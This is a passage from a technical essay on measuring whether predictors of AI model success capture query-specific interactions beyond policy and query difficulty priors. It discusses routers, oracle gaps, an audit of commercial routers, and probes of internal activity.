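Pairwise accuracy has the opposite strengths. Zhang and colleagues' version compares success rates over several attempts. When each policy has only one attempt per query, the measure includes only the queries that one policy solved and the other failed. *The Routing Plateau* calls this single-attempt version *concordance*.

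On query A, only the strong policy succeeds 30% of the time and only the weak policy succeeds 20% of the time. On query B, the figures are 72% and 2%. A predictor that always favours the strong policy is therefore right in 1.02/1.24, or 82%, of the cases where exactly one policy succeeds. This is the best possible score, and it is reached both by the rule that outputs μ(C), which ignores the query, and by the predictor that has learned the interaction backwards.

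The constant prediction and D(x) give both policies the same score, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 0.5. This measure therefore detects a predictor that ignores the policy. It is more informative if we also compute the pairwise accuracy of μ(C) on the same data. In this example the true rates have no advantage over μ(C), because the strong policy is better on both queries. Real sets of policies contain more reversals, where the weaker policy is better on a query, and a predictor that predicts them will do better than μ(C).

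The additive rule achieves the highest possible pairwise accuracy and a better-than-chance within-context AUC, which averages 0.56 over the two policies. A reader would not recognize the rule as a shortcut from these two results without knowing that the true rates have an average AUC of 0.68. The remaining measures compare the predictor with such a rule directly.

### The gain over a prior-only predictor

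The most direct test is to build a good prior-only predictor and see whether the model beats it on fresh data. In the example, the largest possible gain over the additive rule is 0.0225, and none of the shortcuts in the table improves on that rule.

The choice of prior-only predictor matters. A second natural candidate adds the two priors' effects on the log of the odds instead of on the success rate. Test designers call this a *Rasch model*. It gives policy i an ability θ_i and query j a difficulty d_j, and predicts

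$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - d_j)}}$$

Unlike the additive rule, this never predicts below 0 or above 1. Fitting both and using the better one is sensible. A very flexible function of μ(C) and D(x) would be a bad choice for the example, because each of the four pairs has a different combination of priors and the function could memorize the four rates. This is less of a problem with thousands of pairs, since many policies and queries have similar priors.

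The predictor and the baseline should also use the same information. Computing D(x) requires other policies' results on the query, which don't exist for a new query. A predictor that reads only the text may therefore do worse than the additive rule even if it has learned well. For new queries, a better baseline estimates difficulty from simple features of the text, such as its length, subject and vocabulary.

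In the example, the gain of 0.0225 is small relative to the score of 0.2075, but it is all of the avoidable error. We can estimate the unavoidable error from repeated attempts. If a policy solves a query in a fraction m of k attempts, then k·m(1 − m)/(k − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. Averaging this estimate over all policy-query pairs gives an estimate of the lowest possible Brier score, which is 0.185 in the example.

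A predictor can capture the interaction and still score no better than the priors. For example, the predictor trained on data balanced within each policy has the wrong base rates, which raises its Brier score to about 0.216, above the additive rule's 0.2075. To detect what its output adds to the priors, we can fit one regression on the priors alone and another on the priors and the output, then compare them on fresh data. In this example, a logistic regression on the log odds of μ(C) and of the predictor's output can recover all four true rates, which gives the full gain of 0.0225.

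### Correlating the interactions

The last measure isolates the interaction. For policy i and query k, we subtract the policy's average prediction and the query's average prediction, then add back the overall average:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{int}}_{ik} = \hat{y}_{ik} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{i\cdot} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{\cdot k} + \bar{\hat{y}}$$

We do the same to the outcomes and compute the Pearson correlation between the two results. For the ideal predictor, the subtraction gives the true interactions. For the constant, μ(C), D(x) and the additive rule, every entry becomes zero. The predictor that reversed the interaction gets a correlation of −1.

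A table with two rows and two columns has room for only one pattern of interaction, so the correlation can only be +1, −1 or undefined. Larger tables give values in between. Luck also lowers them. In a large table made up of policies and queries like those in the example, the interaction would have a variance of 0.0225 and luck in single attempts a variance of 0.185. The highest correlation that even the ideal predictor could expect would then be

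$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{0.0225 + 0.185}} \approx 0.33$$

Averaging ten attempts per pair raises this limit to 0.74.

This measure avoids bias from a tested outcome contaminating its own prior. After the subtraction, the predictions sum to zero in every row and column, so subtracting averages from the outcomes doesn't change the covariance. A lucky success therefore can't bias the covariance, provided the predictor never used the tested outcomes. If some policies have not attempted some queries, we need to estimate the row and column effects by regression instead of simple averages.

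Correlation ignores scale, so a predictor that includes only a tenth of the interaction would still score +1 in the example. Regressing the outcomes' interaction on the predictions' interaction exposes the problem, since the slope is 1 for the ideal predictor and 10 for this one.

An interaction can also arise without specialization. Suppose the weak policy solves an easy query 90% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, and the strong policy has nine times the weak policy's odds of success on each. The strong policy's success rates are then 98.8% and 90%. It gains only 8.8 points on the easy query, which has less room for improvement, and 40 on the hard one. This creates an interaction of about 0.08 in each cell, which a Rasch model would predict perfectly. A positive interaction correlation is therefore more convincing if it exceeds the Rasch model's on the same data. The example with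 queries A and B doesn't have this ambiguity, since no Rasch model can make A easier for one policy and B easier for the other.

### Routers that reach nearly the same accuracy

Several 2026 studies ran comparable checks on routers and on probes of language models' internal activity. None computed residual orthogonality, so their results don't show what the context and query residuals would have been.

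*The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with between 9 and 112 models to choose from. On average, only 0.22 percentage points of accuracy separated the best five methods on each benchmark. One of the leading methods was *k-nearest neighbours*, which just looks up the models that did well on the most similar training queries.

The routers did far worse than an *oracle*, which sees every model's result and then picks a correct one. The best configuration trailed it by 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark. The paper attributes the gap to routers learning which models are strong overall. On hard queries, which at most about 30% of the models solved, routers chose much the same models as on other queries, most often the strongest model overall. But the correct answers to hard queries came from a much wider range of models. Hard queries made up 9 to 43%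 of the benchmark queries but accounted for 53 to 81% of the gap.

The routers did learn something about individual queries, though. The best single model trailed the oracle by as much as 37.2 points, while the best router never trailed it by more than 29.4 points. So on at least one benchmark, routing beat always using the best single model by at least 7.8 points.

On the researchers' own benchmark of nine models, k-nearest neighbours had a pairwise accuracy of 0.665, and 11 other routers scored 0.637 to 0.667. The paper doesn't give the pairwise accuracy from ranking models by their average success, so these results don't show how much information the routers added beyond the context prior.

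Routers often chose different models, with some pairs disagreeing on as many as 70% of queries, but the accuracy of two routers typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When two routers disagreed, the models they chose were usually both right or both wrong. When only one model was right, each router had chosen it about equally often. A router that captured much more of the interaction than another should have chosen the right model more often in these cases.

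The researchers then tested whether better training would help. They increased the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, used a text encoder about three times as large, and trained the encoder along with the router instead of keeping it frozen. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points. Nearly all of the gain came from using more data and training the encoder, and the larger encoder added only 0.05 points. The improved routers had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.680, compared with 0.667 for the best frozen router. Given the same data and the larger encoder, k-nearest neighbours matched the routers' average accuracy of 69.4% without training the encoder. The eight routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle.

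### How much of the oracle gap a router could close

These results could mean that the text of a query contains little information about which model will solve it, at least in a form that current methods can use. They could also mean that the oracle is a misleading target.

The oracle's accuracy is partly due to luck. In the example with two policies and two queries, at least one policy solves A with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80, and at least one solves B with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, so the oracle's accuracy is 81%. A router given all four true rates would always choose the strong policy and succeed 70% of the time. That is the best a router can achieve, but it is 11 points below the oracle.

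Adding models makes this worse. If nine models each independently solve a query half the time, the oracle succeeds 99.8% of the time, while every router succeeds 50% of the time.

*The Routing Plateau* tested the effect of luck by collecting ten answers from each of the nine models on 5,000 test queries. The researchers counted a model as correct on a query if it won a majority vote over its ten attempts. This lowered the oracle's accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and its lead over the best router from 14.3 to 13.3 points. They concluded that most of the gap did not come from noise in single answers.

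But a small drop doesn't establish that. If nine models each succeed half the time, a given model has a 37.7% chance of getting at least six of ten attempts right, and the chance that at least one of the nine does so is 98.6%. The majority vote would lower the oracle by about one point here too, even though the whole gap is luck. Real models are probably more consistent, which would make more of the real gap attainable, but the test can't measure how much more.

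A majority vote also counts a 60% success rate as 100%. With enough attempts, the strong policy in the example would win the vote on both queries, so the majority-vote oracle would be 100% accurate. The best router would still be 70% accurate on a single answer.

A better target is the best model's true success rate on each query, averaged over all queries. We can estimate this roughly from ten attempts, using five to choose the apparently best model for each query and the other five to measure that model's success rate. Because we don't use the second five to choose the model, lucky successes can't inflate the estimate. It will be slightly low, since we will sometimes choose the wrong model based on only five attempts.

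A router that sees only the query may not reach even this target, because the query may not show which models know an obscure fact. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving routers more information, such as the beginning of each model's answer.

There may also be less to learn than the oracle suggests. Wang and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the results of 26 models on 800 queries, then added terms that let each model specialize:

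$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - d_j + p_i \cdot f_j)}}$$

p_i is a list of a model's strengths, and f_j is a matching list of the query's features. The extra term is in effect an interaction on the log-odds scale. With eight features, the average log loss on held-out outcomes fell from 0.27 to 0.24, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The researchers deliberately made this test generous by using the other 25 models' results on a query to infer its features. A router would have to infer them from the query itself.

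This suggests that the two priors explain most of the predictable differences in that set of models. The interaction may still matter, since 25 single attempts give only a noisy estimate of a query's features. Wang and colleagues also found signs of specialization in an older and more varied set of models, where choosing a model by the query's source worked better than choosing by its difficulty.

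### An audit of commercial routers

Wang and colleagues' main experiment, published in October 2026, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings against a baseline *random router*, which picks between two models by chance. It might send 30% of queries to an expensive model and 70% to a cheap one. Adjusting these shares lets it match the cost of any router that costs between the two models. It is the routing equivalent of a prior-only predictor because it uses the models' average accuracy and cost but not the query.

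None of the 14 settings beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost. Thirteen were significantly worse, by up to 10.5 points. Some of the routers didn't yet have access to Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the researchers repeated the comparison with models available to each router. Five settings were then statistically indistinguishable from random choice, and the others were still worse.

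This is weaker evidence about prediction than it may seem. OpenRouter's routers choose models that are popular for a type of task, without predicting which will succeed. Other routers chose from long lists that included many poor-value models. Wang and colleagues consider the choice of candidate models a more likely cause of the losses than the routing.

They also used the *Goodman–Kruskal gamma* to measure whether routers sent harder queries to stronger models. Among pairs of queries that differ in both difficulty and the strength of the chosen model, gamma is the share in which the harder query got the stronger model minus the share in which the easier one did. No router scored above 0.20. When they compared only queries from the same source, such as one set of mathematics problems, the scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.21, and few were clearly different from zero.

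Comparing queries within a source applies the same idea as within-context AUC. A source's average difficulty is another prior, so a predictor can do well overall by recognizing where a query came from. Wang and colleagues' own difficulty predictor, which used a language model's internal activity to estimate how many of the 26 models would fail a query, shows how much this can matter.

| Gamma between predicted and actual difficulty | All queries | Within a source |
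|---|---|---|
| Training included the query's category | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Training excluded the query's category | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The predictor's overall score collapsed on categories absent from its training data, but its score within sources fell much less. Much of what it had learned from familiar categories was their average difficulty. It retained some predictive ability on unfamiliar queries, though the overall scores alone would suggest it had almost none.

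A router built on this predictor was no more accurate than random choice at the same cost. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so choosing well could add little accuracy. A router's usefulness therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much information its predictor captures.

### Probes and the difficulty of the question

Researchers have trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. When a probe is trained and tested on one model, μ(C) is the same for every query, so it can't act as a shortcut. But the probe may still rely on how hard a question is, without detecting anything about how well this particular model will handle it.

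Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for this with 784 factual questions in three groups. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts, and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. A probe that detected only a question's group could therefore look fairly accurate. Kazei compared the probe with four baselines that had no access to the model's internal activity. They used the question's words and simple features of the text, and the baseline given the most information also used the question's subject and group.

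The probe read the model's activity just before the model began to answer. It was 2.4 points more accurate than the best baseline overall, 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the cutoff, and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure facts. These differences were within the variation between splits of the data. The comparison also slightly favoured the probe, because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

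The probe beat the baselines by much more on another model, Llama 3.2 3B. On PopQA, a public question set, its margin was about 25 points, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, Llama's margin was about 21 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and found no mention of similar training for Qwen. This training might explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test that.

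Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, measured difficulty more directly, using mathematics competition questions with difficulty ratings based on students' results. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the model's success rate, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that used only the question's words and 0.27 for one that used only its length. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe also predicted success better than the difficulty ratings did.

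This shows that the probe's predictions contained information beyond how hard the questions were for people. That information may not be specific to GPT-OSS-20B, because some questions may be hard for language models in general and easy for students. D(x), computed from many other language models, would be a better baseline.

The signal also weakened as the model reasoned for longer. On three sets of mathematics problems, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's average AUC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so at least some of the information was still there but harder to extract.

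### Two attempts at the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) held difficulty completely fixed. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times. A probe read the model's internal activity over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer.

On 1,164 logic questions, Kirin started with a baseline that used the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens. This baseline had an AUC of 0.530, and adding the model's internal activity increased it by 0.153. Kirin then added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length and the number of steps in its proof. The baseline AUC rose to 0.681, and the gain from internal activity fell to 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This was a demanding comparison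 because one of the six facts was the correct option, which would be unknown for a new question. Still, simple question features could account for much of the initial gain.

Kirin also compared pairs of attempts at the same question, one right and one wrong. The question's difficulty is the same for both attempts, so recognizing hard questions can't help. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of the 73 pairs (interval 64 to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%.

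This information is different from the interaction. The policy and the query are the same for both attempts, so even a predictor given every true success rate would have to score them equally and treat any difference between them as chance. Kirin's probe can do better because it uses the beginning of each attempt.

The information may be available in the text, not just in the model's internal activity. A simple classifier that read the words of the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. Timing also seems to matter. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt was the first to state its answer, but only 52% otherwise. It may have been detecting which attempt would state its answer sooner.

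Kirin could not establish the effect elsewhere. The probe was correct on 53% of 253 pairs from the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, and on 57% of 102 pairs from a closely related model's answers to the logic questions. Both intervals included 50%.
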